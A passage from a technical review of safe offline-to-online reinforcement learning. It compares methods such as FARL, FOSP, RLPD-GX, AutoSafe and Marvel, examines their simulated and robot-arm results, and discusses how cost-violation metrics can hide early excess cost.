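Differences in the logs matter too. GOLD had around 100,000 near-optimal demonstrations per benchmark task. The BallCircle log has only 886 trajectories of mixed quality, and Chen and colleagues added data from a random policy to vary the quality of their logs. A guide with a return of 166 on BallCircle hardly visits the fast, safe states needed for a return of about 600, so it fails the coverage condition that Jump-Start relies on. But the guide's return can't be the whole explanation, because on CarRun the CPQ guide had a return of 544, close to the best that any method reached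 after live training, and Jump-Start still fell to 126.6.

Training budgets are harder to compare. Uchendu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues allowed a million live steps on the maze tasks, while Chen and colleagues' 500 updates on BallCircle, at three episodes each, amount to 300,000 steps. On HalfCheetah, however, the same calculation gives 12 million steps, and Jump-Start still ended with a return of only 27.6. Training from scratch reached 1,074.3, though its cost of 28.8 was over the limit. Too little live experience is therefore unlikely to explain Jump-Start's low return there. The number of policy updates may matter more, since Zhang and colleagues made a million and Chen and colleagues count between 500 and 4,000.

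Even tasks with similar names may not match. IQL from scratch had a return of 630.7 on Car-Circle in the GOLD experiments, while no method in Chen and colleagues' comparison exceeded 342 on CarCircle. Episode lengths or reward scales probably differ, so the costs are not directly comparable either.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

Chen and colleagues left GOLD out because they considered its large pretrained model an unfair advantage over small policy networks. But they trained a constrained decision transformer with around 600,000 parameters, slightly fewer than the 670,000 Li and colleagues report. On BallCircle it had a return of 521.7 and a cost of 18.3 before live training. They then fine-tuned it directly, which lowered the return to 468.7 and the cost to 9.3, but did not use it to guide a smaller network. It already met the cost limit and would have been a far better guide than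 the CPQ policy.

A fair test would compare these two guides using the same log, new policy network, initial critics, cost limit, handover schedule, and number of live steps and updates. It would pair each guide with both learners, IQL with a fixed weight and SAC-lag with an adaptive multiplier, because the existing experiments change the guide and the learner together. Runs with $h=0$ would show what the guide adds. At least one of these runs should have the log in its replay buffer. GOLD's baselines from scratch had neither a guide nor demonstrations, so some of GOLD's advantage may come from the demonstrations alone.

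If choosing the fixed weight requires live runs, the cost incurred in those runs should count towards the budget. Cost should also be totalled separately for the guide's steps and the new policy's steps in every live episode. Otherwise, a fall in average cost could mean that the new policy is learning to be safe, or only that a high-cost guide is acting for less of the episode.

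## Replacing unsafe actions, in simulation and on physical robots

A frozen guide like the one in GOLD acts for a planned share of each episode, whether or not danger is near. Action replacement gives the new policy control from the first live step but checks every action. If the predicted danger exceeds a threshold, the robot takes a different action. Unlike a multiplier update, this check happens before any cost occurs.

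### Checking each action before it runs

The scheme goes back to two methods from 2020. Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, has a task policy that pursues reward and a recovery policy that avoids violations. Before live training, it learns from logged data which actions lead to violations. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, use it as a baseline and give its cost critic's target as

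$$y=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,Q_c(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

The cost $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The factor $1-c$ stops the count at the first violation, so the critic predicts a discounted probability of failure. The executed action is then

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & Q_c(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon\\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

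For example, if the discount factor were 0.9 and the threshold 0.3, a violation that is certain to happen would trigger a replacement up to 11 steps ahead, while one with a 50% chance of happening would trigger it only up to 4 steps ahead.

Conservative Safety Critics, by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, trains its critic to overestimate the chance of failure. When the critic rejects an action, the method samples another from the same policy, so it needs no recovery policy.

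### Predicting failures a few steps ahead

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, apply the scheme to robots that need human help after a failure, for example because they have broken a glass or pushed an object out of reach. (This is not the team behind GOLD.) Their method, FARL, has an offline and a live phase:

1. The task policy imitates demonstrations of the task and then improves on the same data through the clipped objective of proximal policy optimisation (PPO).
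2. The recovery policy goes through the same training on demonstrations of avoiding or escaping from near-failures.
3. A world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action, learns from task demonstrations and recorded failures.
4. In live training, the task policy proposes an action, and the world model simulates it and the next few steps.
5. If the predicted danger is within the threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses.
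6. PPO updates the task policy on the resulting transitions, including those in which the recovery policy acted. The recovery policy and the world model stay frozen.

The predicted danger is a discounted sum over a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$\hat C_H(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,C_\theta(z_i,a_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is the world model's compressed description of the state, and $C_\theta$ is its prediction of failure at that step. After the first action, the simulation follows the current task policy. Recovery RL's critic summarises the whole future in one number, while FARL simulates only the near future, which Li and colleagues found sufficient for their tasks.

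A short horizon can miss delayed failures. At five decisions per second, a five-step horizon covers one second. If a ball crosses the boundary two seconds after the robot kicks it, the simulation ends before the failure, and by the time a later simulation predicts it, the ball may be out of reach.

The threshold also permits some risk at every decision. If the policy keeps choosing actions with a 5% chance of failure within the horizon, the chance of at least one failure over ten horizons is 40%, even with a perfect predictor.

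### FARL's simulated failures

The simulated trials used FailureBench, a set of four tasks for a robot arm. The arm pushes a puck without leaving a marked area, knocks a ball into a goal within a boundary, pushes a fragile object past a wall, or pushes an object around a vase. For each task, the offline data consisted of 20 task demonstrations, 120 recovery demonstrations and between 20,000 and 200,000 steps from failing trajectories. Live training lasted a million steps.

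FARL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes on average than Uni-O4, which does the same kind of offline-to-online training without a safety check, and up to 65.8% fewer on a single task. Its returns were similar or higher. Li and colleagues also replaced each of the two safety components in turn. One variant used Recovery RL's critic to predict danger. The other kept the world model but chose recovery actions by planning, which means simulating many random action sequences and picking the best of those that look safe. The table gives the average number of failed episodes.

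| Task | FARL | Recovery RL's critic | Planned recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both components made the most difference with the rolling ball, where the simpler critic increased failures by 92% and planned recovery increased them by 130%. On Obstructed Push, the differences are smaller than FARL's standard deviation of 711, so they may be due to chance.

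Even FARL failed once every 295 to 1,140 live steps, depending on the task. On a robot that makes five decisions per second, this would mean a failure every one to four minutes for about 55 hours. These counts exclude the failures that Li and colleagues produced beforehand, when they added noise to the offline policy's actions to collect training data for the world model. Those failures do no damage in simulation, but on a real robot they should be included in the total.

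Three constrained algorithms that started from the same offline policy ended with much lower returns than FARL. On Bounded Push, for example, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier reached 421, while FARL reached 4,594. Li and colleagues suggest that the constrained objectives pull the policy away from what it learned offline. The comparison covers only returns, so it doesn't show which method failed more often.

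### FARL on a robot arm

The physical trials used a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm common in research laboratories. In the first task, the arm pushed an object to a spot behind a wall, and any contact with the wall counted as breakage. In the second, it pushed an object past a decorative flower that a person moved at random. In the third, it kicked a ball across uneven artificial turf. For each task, it took 30 to 60 minutes to collect the demonstrations by remote control, including those in which the operator deliberately made the robot fail.

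For each task, Li and colleagues compared 50 episodes of live training with FARL against 50 with Uni-O4. FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average. The corresponding plot counts failing state-action pairs, not episodes, so a failure lasting several steps may count several times. The number of times a person had to step in could therefore have fallen by a different percentage. The team doesn't say whether it repeated the sessions.

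They also report that performance rose by 11.3%. This figure matches the average gain of FARL over its own starting point, and the same calculation for Uni-O4 gives 15.0%. FARL began with a higher return on all three tasks and finished higher on two:

| Task | Uni-O4, before and after | FARL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile Push Wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Disturbed Push | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
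| Bounded Soccer | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

The trials therefore support the claim that FARL reduces failures without an obvious loss of return, but they do not show that it makes the policy improve faster.

### FOSP's world model and safety guidance

FOSP works from camera images. Its world model, which extends the general-purpose reinforcement learning method DreamerV3, compresses each image into a latent state and predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. FOSP can therefore train on imagined trajectories as well as logged ones.

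Offline, the policy learns by imitating logged actions, with a weight for each:

$$w=u\,e^{\beta_1A_r}+(1-u)\,e^{-\beta_2A_c}.$$

The number $u$ is the estimated probability that the agent will stay safe from this state on. $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward and cost the action is expected to bring than is normal for the state, and both coefficients $\beta$ are 10. At $u=0.9$, a bold action with $A_r=A_c=0.1$ has a weight of 2.48, and a careful one with $A_r=A_c=-0.1$ has a weight of 0.60. At $u=0.1$, the weights are reversed. The policy therefore learns to pursue reward in states where the agent will probably stay safe and to reduce cost in other states.

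In the offline stage of Cao and colleagues' method, the imitation step uses only logged actions, but the critics' loss also includes imagined trajectories in which the policy chooses the actions. Errors about unfamiliar actions can therefore still enter through the world model, although the paper presents the offline stage as restricted to logged actions, as in implicit Q-learning.

For live training, FOSP uses Policy Expansion with a score that also counts predicted cost:

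$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\frac{Q_r(s,a)}{Q_{\max}}-\frac{Q_c(s,a)}{C_{\max}}$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are upper bounds on total reward and cost. Unlike the threshold scheme, this way of choosing between the two policies makes an action with a high predicted cost less likely but never rules it out. The new policy trains without the offline limit on how far it can depart from the logged data, and the world model and critics keep learning from live data.

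The preference may also be weak. If both fractions lie between 0 and 1, two scores can differ by at most 2. With the listed temperature of 10, the frozen policy would act between 45% and 55% of the time, whatever the critics predict. If 10 is instead the inverse temperature, a difference of 0.1 would raise the higher-scoring action's probability to 73%, which seems closer to the intended behavior.

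### FOSP's costs during fine-tuning

The simulated trials covered five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. The log for each task held 600 trajectories in equal parts from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. Average cost developed as follows:

| Task | Before live training | 20,000 steps | 50,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.45 | 3.40 | 2.72 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
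| PointButton1 | 9.62 | 8.64 | 6.66 | 4.87 | 2.19 |
| PointPush1 | 18.12 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.09 | 0.16 |
| PointGoal2 | 7.56 | 1.49 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.62 | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

Cost more than doubled on PointGoal1 before it fell. On the other four tasks, it was already lower at the first checkpoint. Return dipped slightly on three tasks at that checkpoint but ended higher on all five.

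An image-based version of Recovery RL also reached a low final cost, averaging 0.91 against FOSP's 0.54, but its average return was only 6.7, compared with FOSP's 16.6. Frequent needless replacements could explain the lower return, but this version also used a different world model and chose recovery actions by planning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the switching rule.

Cao and colleagues trained FOSP on a Franka arm to reach a target without touching obstacles in a 25 by 25 cm square. The log contained 200 remote-controlled trajectories, 50 of which touched an obstacle. They then changed the shape or number of obstacles, or the shape of the target, and fine-tuned the policy on each new scene. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of tests with a collision, over 20 tests.

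| New scene | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% / 50% | 45% / 40% | 65% / 20% |
| 2 | 30% / 50% | 35% / 45% | 60% / 30% |
| 3 | 20% / 60% | 40% / 40% | 50% / 20% |

Over the three scenes, collisions fell from 32 of 60 tests before fine-tuning to 25 during it and 14 after it. If the tests were independent, chance is unlikely to explain the overall drop. The rate for any one scene is much less certain, since 4 collisions in 20 tests are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%.

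An appendix describes FOSP as learning with zero constraint violations in these scenes, unlike a baseline. That may be true of the trajectories pictured there, but the collision rates show that it is not true in general. The rates during fine-tuning matter most for the transition to live training. Collisions did not jump then, but the robot still hit something in about two of every five tests.

### Enforcing a given rule

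*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that RLPD-GX is given a rule $g(s,a)$ that equals 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones, so it does not have to learn which actions are dangerous. The method later appeared at ACL, a language-processing conference, under a new title, *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026).

The learner explores without restrictions and proposes an action $a$. A projection step, the Guardian, then executes the nearest permitted action:

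$$a_{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a':\,g(s,a')=1}\lVert a'-a\rVert^2.$$

If a car's policy proposes a steering angle of 0.8 where the rule allows at most 0.5, the car steers at 0.5. The critic's target follows the same rule and counts only permitted actions in the next state. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose a forbidden action with a value of 10 or a permitted one with a value of 4. An ordinary target would use their average, 7, but this one uses 4 because the agent will never execute the forbidden action.

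The guarantee concerns this guarded update. Let $\mathcal T$ be the exact version of it, which takes the best permitted action in every next state. For any two value functions,

$$\lVert\mathcal T Q_1-\mathcal T Q_2\rVert_\infty\le\gamma\,\lVert Q_1-\mathcal Q_2\rVert_\infty.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, and the values converge to a unique solution. With $\gamma=0.99$, halving the error takes at most 69 rounds.

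The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 and at least one permitted action in every state. The last condition is awkward for physical systems, because the rule would have to label some action "safe" even when a car can no longer avoid a crash. The proof also takes the rule as given. A rule that permits every action meets all the conditions, so the theorem doesn't show how many dangers the rule catches. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks that approximate the values in practice.

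Cai and colleagues tested RLPD-GX only on Atari video games, where the "nearest" action has no obvious meaning because the actions are joystick and button combinations. If each action is encoded as a one-hot vector (a list of zeros with a single one), all other actions are equally far away. The method averaged 3.02 times the human score over 26 games with 100,000 steps each. In the submarine game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. Since violations still occurred, either this test ran without the Guardian or the rule missed some dangers.

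### Blending with a certified controller

AutoSafe replaces the on-off switch with a gradual one. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, a different team from FOSP's, combine the learner's action with that of a safe controller:

$$a_{\text{exec}}=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the controller's share of the action and has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier. It depends on the safety margin $m$, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

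$$\lambda=\frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^p-1}.$$

The safe controller takes over later when $p$ is larger. Halfway to the boundary, its share of the executed action is 38% for $p=1$ and 8% for $p=5$. At a margin of 0.1, the shares are 85% and 60%, and at the boundary the safe controller takes over completely. The blend also reduces random exploration near the boundary, since the standard deviation of the executed action is multiplied by $1-\lambda$.

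The controller and the margin come from a mathematical model of the system, not from logged failures. Engineers calculate a region of states that the controller can keep the system within if the model is accurate. The simulated trials used five seeds. Each cell gives the return, then the number of violations.

| Task | Learner alone | Hard switching | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478.6 / 74.4 | 384.5 / 0 | 477.7 / 0 |
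| Glucose control | −155.0 / 24.4 | −124.0 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 / 2,437.2 | 17.5 / 50.0 | 740.8 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 / 1,895.6 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

Hard switching used the same type of certified controller but still had 50 violations with the quadrotor drone, so certifying the controller evidently does not always guarantee that the whole system is safe. A Lagrangian method did worse than the unprotected learner on three of the four tasks, with more than 260,000 violations on the quadrotor.

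AutoSafe also trains $p$ to increase reward. When the task's goal conflicted more strongly with the controller's, $p$ rose and the controller's share fell. This helps performance but moves the intervention closer to the boundary, leaving less room for model error.

In three runs on a physical cart-pole, a cart that balances an upright pole, a small onboard computer ran the policy at 50 decisions per second while a remote workstation updated it. Cao and colleagues report that the interaction was safe and that the controller's share of control fell as performance improved. AutoSafe has no offline stage, so these runs are only indirect evidence about the switch from logged data to live training. A certified controller could protect a policy trained offline in the same way, but this remains untested for the abrupt change in behaviour at the switch.

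SPAARS (2026) intervenes earlier still, by restricting exploration to a learned action space so that the policy can't propose arbitrary actions. But how well this works depends on how good the learned space is, and an action that is harmless in one state may be dangerous in another.

### What the learner misses when its actions are replaced

Replacing an unsafe action prevents the violation, but it also removes the experience that would have taught the policy to avoid it. How much the policy can still learn depends on whether the algorithm records the original action or the replacement.

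Suppose a car's policy selects full speed towards a wall and the recovery policy brakes instead. If the algorithm records full speed together with the outcome of braking, the critic wrongly learns that full speed is harmless. If it records braking, the critic learns the right value for braking but nothing about the crash that full speed would cause.

FARL records the action that the robot executed. PPO computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. For actions that turned out well, it stops increasing this ratio at a limit, often 1.2. If the task policy gave the recovery action a density of 0.001, the update stops raising it at 0.0012. The risky action isn't in the data, so nothing lowers its probability directly, and the task policy may continue to propose it for a long time.

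Li and colleagues argue that replacing unsafe actions helps learning, and they derive a lower bound on the benefit. The bound grows with the share of risky actions and with the advantage of safe actions over risky ones. It assumes that safe actions also earn more reward on average and that the recovery policy almost always finds a safe action. The proof measures the baseline's improvement by the average advantage of the policy's own actions, which is zero by definition. It therefore shows that the executed actions are better than the proposed ones, without showing that the policy learns more from them.

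AutoSafe tested how replacing actions affects learning in a simulated cart-pole. The safe controller always steered towards position 0, while the task required reaching 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. With hard switching, interventions became rarer at first, but for the 0.1 and 0.2 metre targets they stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's error rose sharply. With blending, the safe controller's share of the action kept falling. A likely reason is that the learner's action still affects the outcome unless $\lambda$ is 1. At $\lambda=0.9$, a tenth of any change in the proposed action reaches the motor, and a tenth of the learning signal gets back to the learner.

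The RLPD-GX ablations also suggest that the critic has to take the replacement into account. They compared the full method on six games with two variants, one without the Guardian and one that enforced the rule on executed actions but used ordinary critic targets. On Amidar, the full method scored 286, compared with 172 without the Guardian and 193 with enforcement alone. Across the six games, enforcement alone kept at most 30% of the Guardian's benefit, and on Breakout and Qbert it did worse than the variant without the Guardian.

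Guarded targets only partly solve the problem. RLPD-GX still updates the learner towards any action with a high predicted value, whether or not the action is permitted. The projection always replaces forbidden actions, so live data never correct their predicted values, and the learner may keep proposing them.

A low cost from executed actions is therefore weak evidence that the policy itself has become safe. A better measure is how often the policy proposes a forbidden action. Cai and colleagues recorded this rate during the first 20,000 steps in six games, but only to compare ways of sampling the training data. If the rate is still high after training, removing the safety check would start a second transition, this time without protection.

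### Missed dangers, false alarms and unfamiliar states

A danger predictor can miss a dangerous action or reject a safe one, and changing its threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. AutoSafe's cart-pole and quadrotor experiments varied a similar setting, the margin at which the safe controller takes over. A larger margin made behaviour more conservative, while a smaller one led to more violations.

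Because dangerous actions are usually rare, even an accurate predictor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly rejects 2% of safe ones, and that one action in a thousand is dangerous. Over 100,000 steps, it catches 95 dangerous actions, misses 5 and rejects 1,998 safe ones. If one action in a hundred is dangerous after the switch to live training, the same error rates produce 50 misses. The predictor may well also become less accurate, since the new actions are less like those it was trained on.

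Li and colleagues report neither error rate for FARL, but their component tests give partial evidence. With the same recovery policy, Recovery RL's critic led to more failures, which suggests that it missed more dangers or noticed them later. The failure counts don't show how often FARL interfered with safe actions. The returns suggest that false alarms did little harm on these tasks, though they might do more where the recovery action is to stop or turn back.

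FOSP's dataset experiments show that a policy's ability to avoid danger depends strongly on the logged data. A policy trained only on safe trajectories had high reward but also high cost, because the world model had learned to predict zero cost everywhere. This agrees with the PROCO results on safe logs. Training only on unsafe trajectories made the policy too cautious to complete the task.

The recovery policy also has an out-of-distribution problem. FARL trains it to imitate demonstrations from particular near-failures, then freezes it because Li and colleagues considered the failure data too limited for further training. Meanwhile, the task policy keeps changing and may reach faster or less familiar near-failures. The world model is frozen too, so it and the recovery policy may fail in the same states. For example, if the robot pushes an object harder than in any demonstration, the world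 model may predict the danger late, and the recovery policy may then respond with a movement suited to a slower object.

FOSP avoids part of this problem by updating its world model and critics during live training, but it must first collect experience in the new states. When Cao and colleagues moved it to a simulated task with the same goal but entirely different surroundings, it could not recognise hazards or targets and struggled to complete the task. AutoSafe's controller needs no demonstrations, but its certificate depends on the system model and on known boundaries. RLPD-GX depends on the knowledge of whoever writes its rule. Each method therefore needs reliable knowledge of danger before live training begins, and none can get it from a log that lacks the relevant failures.

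### From laboratory robots to deployed ones

The physical trials with FARL, FOSP and AutoSafe show that these methods can work despite real sensors, delays and friction. FARL's result is the most relevant to the move from logged data to live training because it compares failures during live training with and without the safety check. FOSP's trials also include changed scenes, although other changes could have given a different result. The cart-pole runs show that a small onboard computer is fast enough for AutoSafe.

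All three sets of trials took place in laboratories, and no paper reports results from a deployed robot. The robots worked in small, prepared areas with known types of failure, and a person could reset the scene. In FARL's trials, a detector tracked the objects partly by their colour, and the "fragile" object could count as broken without actually breaking. Cao and colleagues call FOSP's reaching task preliminary. They found its results unstable and sensitive to the learning rate, and performance was poor when something blocked the camera's view.

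The number of episodes also limits the conclusions. If a robot completed 50 independent episodes without failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a deployed robot running 1,000 episodes a day could fail nearly 60 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failure-free episodes under the conditions of actual use, and a policy that continues to learn would change during those episodes.

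## What reported average costs show about the transition

Li and colleagues counted the failed episodes during FARL's live training. Most studies of the move from logged data instead report average costs, often only for the trained policy. Such an average can obscure excess cost in the first live episodes, to a degree that depends on the measure.

### Seven measures of violation

Let $C_i$ be the cost of live episode $i$, $T_i$ its number of steps and $\kappa$ the cost limit. The main measures are:

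- Final average cost: the average over the last few episodes, or over separate tests of the trained policy.
- Checkpoint cost: the same average at a chosen point during training.
- Cumulative cost: $\sum_i C_i$ over all live episodes.
- Cost rate: $\sum_i C_i / \sum_i T_i$, the average cost per live step over all of training.
- Total excess cost: $\sum_i \max(0, C_i-\kappa)$.
- Peak cost: the largest $C_i$.
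- Share over the limit: the fraction of episodes with $C_i>\kappa$.

Suppose two training runs each have 100 episodes of 200 steps and a cost limit of 20. Run A has a cost of 18 in every episode. Run B has a cost of 108 in each of the first ten episodes and 8 in each of the other 90.

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final average cost | 18 | 8 |
| Checkpoint cost after 20 episodes | 18 | 8 |
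| Cumulative cost | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Cost rate | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total excess cost | 0 | 880 |
| Peak cost | 18 | 108 |
| Share over the limit | 0% | 10% |

Run B looks safer by final cost and at the checkpoint, although a checkpoint after five episodes would have shown the spike. Both runs average 18 per episode, so cumulative cost and cost rate can't distinguish them. Only the last three measures show that run B broke the limit.

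Total excess cost still doesn't show how the violations were distributed. A third run, with 88 episodes at a cost of 30 and 12 at a cost of 8, also has a total excess of 880, but its peak cost is 30 and 88% of its episodes are over the limit. It is worse than run B if many small violations do more damage than a few large ones.

A report of peak cost should also give the number of episodes, because the maximum of noisy episode costs tends to grow as more episodes are run. If a policy's costs follow a normal distribution with an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, the highest cost will be around 22 in 60 episodes and around 25 in 1,500, even though the policy hasn't changed.

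### Cost rate or excess cost

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommended reporting three figures for each training run: the trained policy's return, its cost, and the cost rate over all of training. They preferred the cost rate to a sum of violations because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, whether or not the episode is over the limit. The cost rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives a figure that can be compared with the limit. For both runs above, that figure is $0.09\times200=18$. They wanted measures of safety during training to cover everything the agent does, rather than separate test episodes.

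A run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and a very long run can have a low cost rate despite a bad start. If run B continued for another 900 episodes at a cost of 8 each, its average cost would fall from 18 to 9, but its excess cost would still be 880.

Another argument in the same paper supports using excess cost. Ray and colleagues defend constraints by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit marks that point. Run B incurs 900 more units of cost than run A in the first ten episodes and 900 fewer in the last 90, and these differences cancel in the cost rate. If costs below the limit are harmless, the later reduction has no safety benefit and shouldn't offset the spike.

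This reasoning depends on how well the limit marks the point at which damage begins. Chen and colleagues use a limit of 20 in all ten of their environments, whether episodes last 100 steps or 1,000, so 20 is a benchmark convention and probably not that point. When the limit is arbitrary, the cost rate has the advantage of not depending on it. A study that has recorded the cost of each episode can report both measures without collecting more data.

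The choice between measuring final violation and measuring cost rate over training can change which algorithm looks safer. Ray and colleagues compared two Lagrangian methods on the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, with three seeds per task, and scaled the results so that ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, scores 1 on every measure. The version built on trust region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO, had a smaller final violation than the PPO version (0.018 against 0.026) but a higher cost rate (0.265 against 0.245). These gaps are small enough that chance might explain them.

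Stooke and colleagues set a goal that is closer to what matters in a transition. They aim to maximise the return of the current policy while every policy up to that point keeps within the limit. Run B fails this requirement in its first ten episodes, whatever happens later. Their sum of violations is less strict, because it averages the episode costs of each policy before subtracting the limit. Averaging first can lower the measured excess but never raise it. For example, if one policy produces three episodes with costs of 50, 5 and 5, the average equals the limit of 20 and adds nothing to the sum, although the first episode was 30 over the limit.

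### Marvel's benchmark results

The most detailed benchmark of the transition is for Marvel, which re-fits both critics and adapts the multiplier. Chen and colleagues, who published the journal version in 2026, trained policies offline with CPQ and continued training them live with SAC-lag, using five seeds. Their main table lists return and cost after 20% of live training and at the end. In the last four rows below, BEAR-lag replaces CPQ.

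The comparison includes training from scratch, the plain warm start, and SO2, a method for tasks without a cost. SO2 updates the critics more often and adds noise to actions during those updates. Chen and colleagues added their adaptive multiplier controller to SO2.

| Task and point in training | Marvel | From scratch | Warm start | SO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, 20% | 580.3 / 19.2 | 170.8 / 88.9 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 54.4 / 0.0 |
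| BallCircle, end | 603.9 / 19.8 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 58.4 / 2.0 |
| BallRun, 20% | 276.0 / 5.8 | 1,055.9 / 75.4 | 346.3 / 22.1 | 338.6 / 19.9 |
| BallRun, end | 306.6 / 5.5 | 315.2 / 5.6 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 286.8 / 12.1 |
| CarCircle, 20% | 330.6 / 18.8 | 49.1 / 16.4 | 73.2 / 71.1 | 69.3 / 17.6 |
| CarCircle, end | 341.3 / 19.5 | 115.2 / 12.7 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 115.9 / 9.1 |
| CarRun, 20% | 537.9 / 17.0 | 337.1 / 74.3 | 383.9 / 64.4 | 510.2 / 17.3 |
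| CarRun, end | 547.5 / 18.2 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 522.2 / 16.2 |
| AntCircle, 20% | 4.0 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 2.4 / 0.0 |
| AntCircle, end | 5.6 / 0.9 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 3.7 / 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah, 20% | 1,343.6 / 19.2 | 39.3 / 0.0 | 1,695.9 / 180.5 | 1,169.5 / 27.1 |
| HalfCheetah, end | 1,544.8 / 20.0 | 1,074.3 / 28.8 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 559.4 / 23.9 |
| BallCircle (BEAR-lag), 20% | 621.1 / 19.2 | 170.8 / 88.9 | 174.5 / 101.9 | −9.8 / 135.1 |
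| BallCircle (BEAR-lag), end | 552.3 / 15.2 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 440.2 / 100.0 | 71.8 / 16.6 |
| CarRun (BEAR-lag), 20% | 410.3 / 60.0 | 337.1 / 74.3 | 398.7 / 38.1 | 191.1 / 1.3 |
| CarRun (BEAR-lag), end | 510.5 / 19.2 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 204.6 / 50.1 | −59.6 / 0.0 |

Marvel exceeds the cost limit in only one of its 16 entries, compared with ten for the warm start and three for SO2. After 100 updates on BallCircle, Marvel had a return of 580.3 at a cost of 19.2, while the warm start had a return of 54.7 at zero cost. On CarRun, the CPQ policy began live training at a cost of 72, and Marvel reduced this to 17.0 while losing about 1% of the return.

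Marvel doesn't lead on every task. On BallRun, SO2 had a higher return than Marvel at the first checkpoint while staying within the cost limit, and training from scratch was slightly ahead at the end. On AntCircle, every method in the table had a return near zero. SO2 came close to Marvel on CarRun, so re-fitting the critics may matter less there than on BallCircle. The table gives no spread across the five seeds, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

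Even one early checkpoint can reveal high costs that the final figure leaves out. On BallCircle, training from scratch ended with a lower cost than Marvel (10.9 against 19.8), but its cost at the first checkpoint was 88.9. On HalfCheetah, the warm start's cost was 180.5 at an early checkpoint and ended at 15.4, well within the limit.

### Cal-QL and the fine-tuned decision transformer

Chen and colleagues ran two further baselines on BallCircle, BallRun, CarCircle and CarRun, both with the adaptive controller. Cal-QL, a method for tasks without a cost, calibrates the reward critic so that the pessimism of offline training doesn't push its value estimates too low. It performed reasonably well, but worse than Marvel. The other baseline, SAC-lag with the logged data added to its replay buffer, ended with a cost far above the limit. They show both results only as curves.

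They also fine-tuned the constrained decision transformer, with these returns and costs:

| Task | Before live training | After live training |
|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 521.7 / 18.3 | 468.7 / 9.3 |
| BallRun | 448.5 / 48.5 | 449.0 / 50.3 |
| CarCircle | 328.7 / 18.1 | 320.2 / 23.1 |
| CarRun | 553.9 / 25.1 | 542.0 / 23.3 |
| AntCircle | 221.6 / 54.7 | 161.2 / 36.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,358.0 / 24.3 | 1,536.7 / 3.9 |

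The transformer ended over the cost limit on four of the six tasks, and on CarCircle it crossed the limit during live training. Marvel was within the limit on all six. But on HalfCheetah, the transformer came within 1% of Marvel's return at a fifth of the cost, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Marvel is superior to baselines with larger models. On AntCircle, Marvel ended with a cost of 0.9 but a return of only 5.6, which is low compared with the transformer's, so it was safe mainly because it hardly attempted the task.

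These results give the cost only at the start and end of live training, so a transformer whose cost rose to 100 in between and then came back down would have the same two entries.

### The episodes before the first checkpoint

The main table has a similar gap. Its first entry for BallCircle comes after 100 updates of three episodes each, which is 300 live episodes, or 60,000 steps. Marvel came close to its best result within about 20 updates, or 60 episodes, so most of the change in behaviour had already happened about 240 episodes before that entry.

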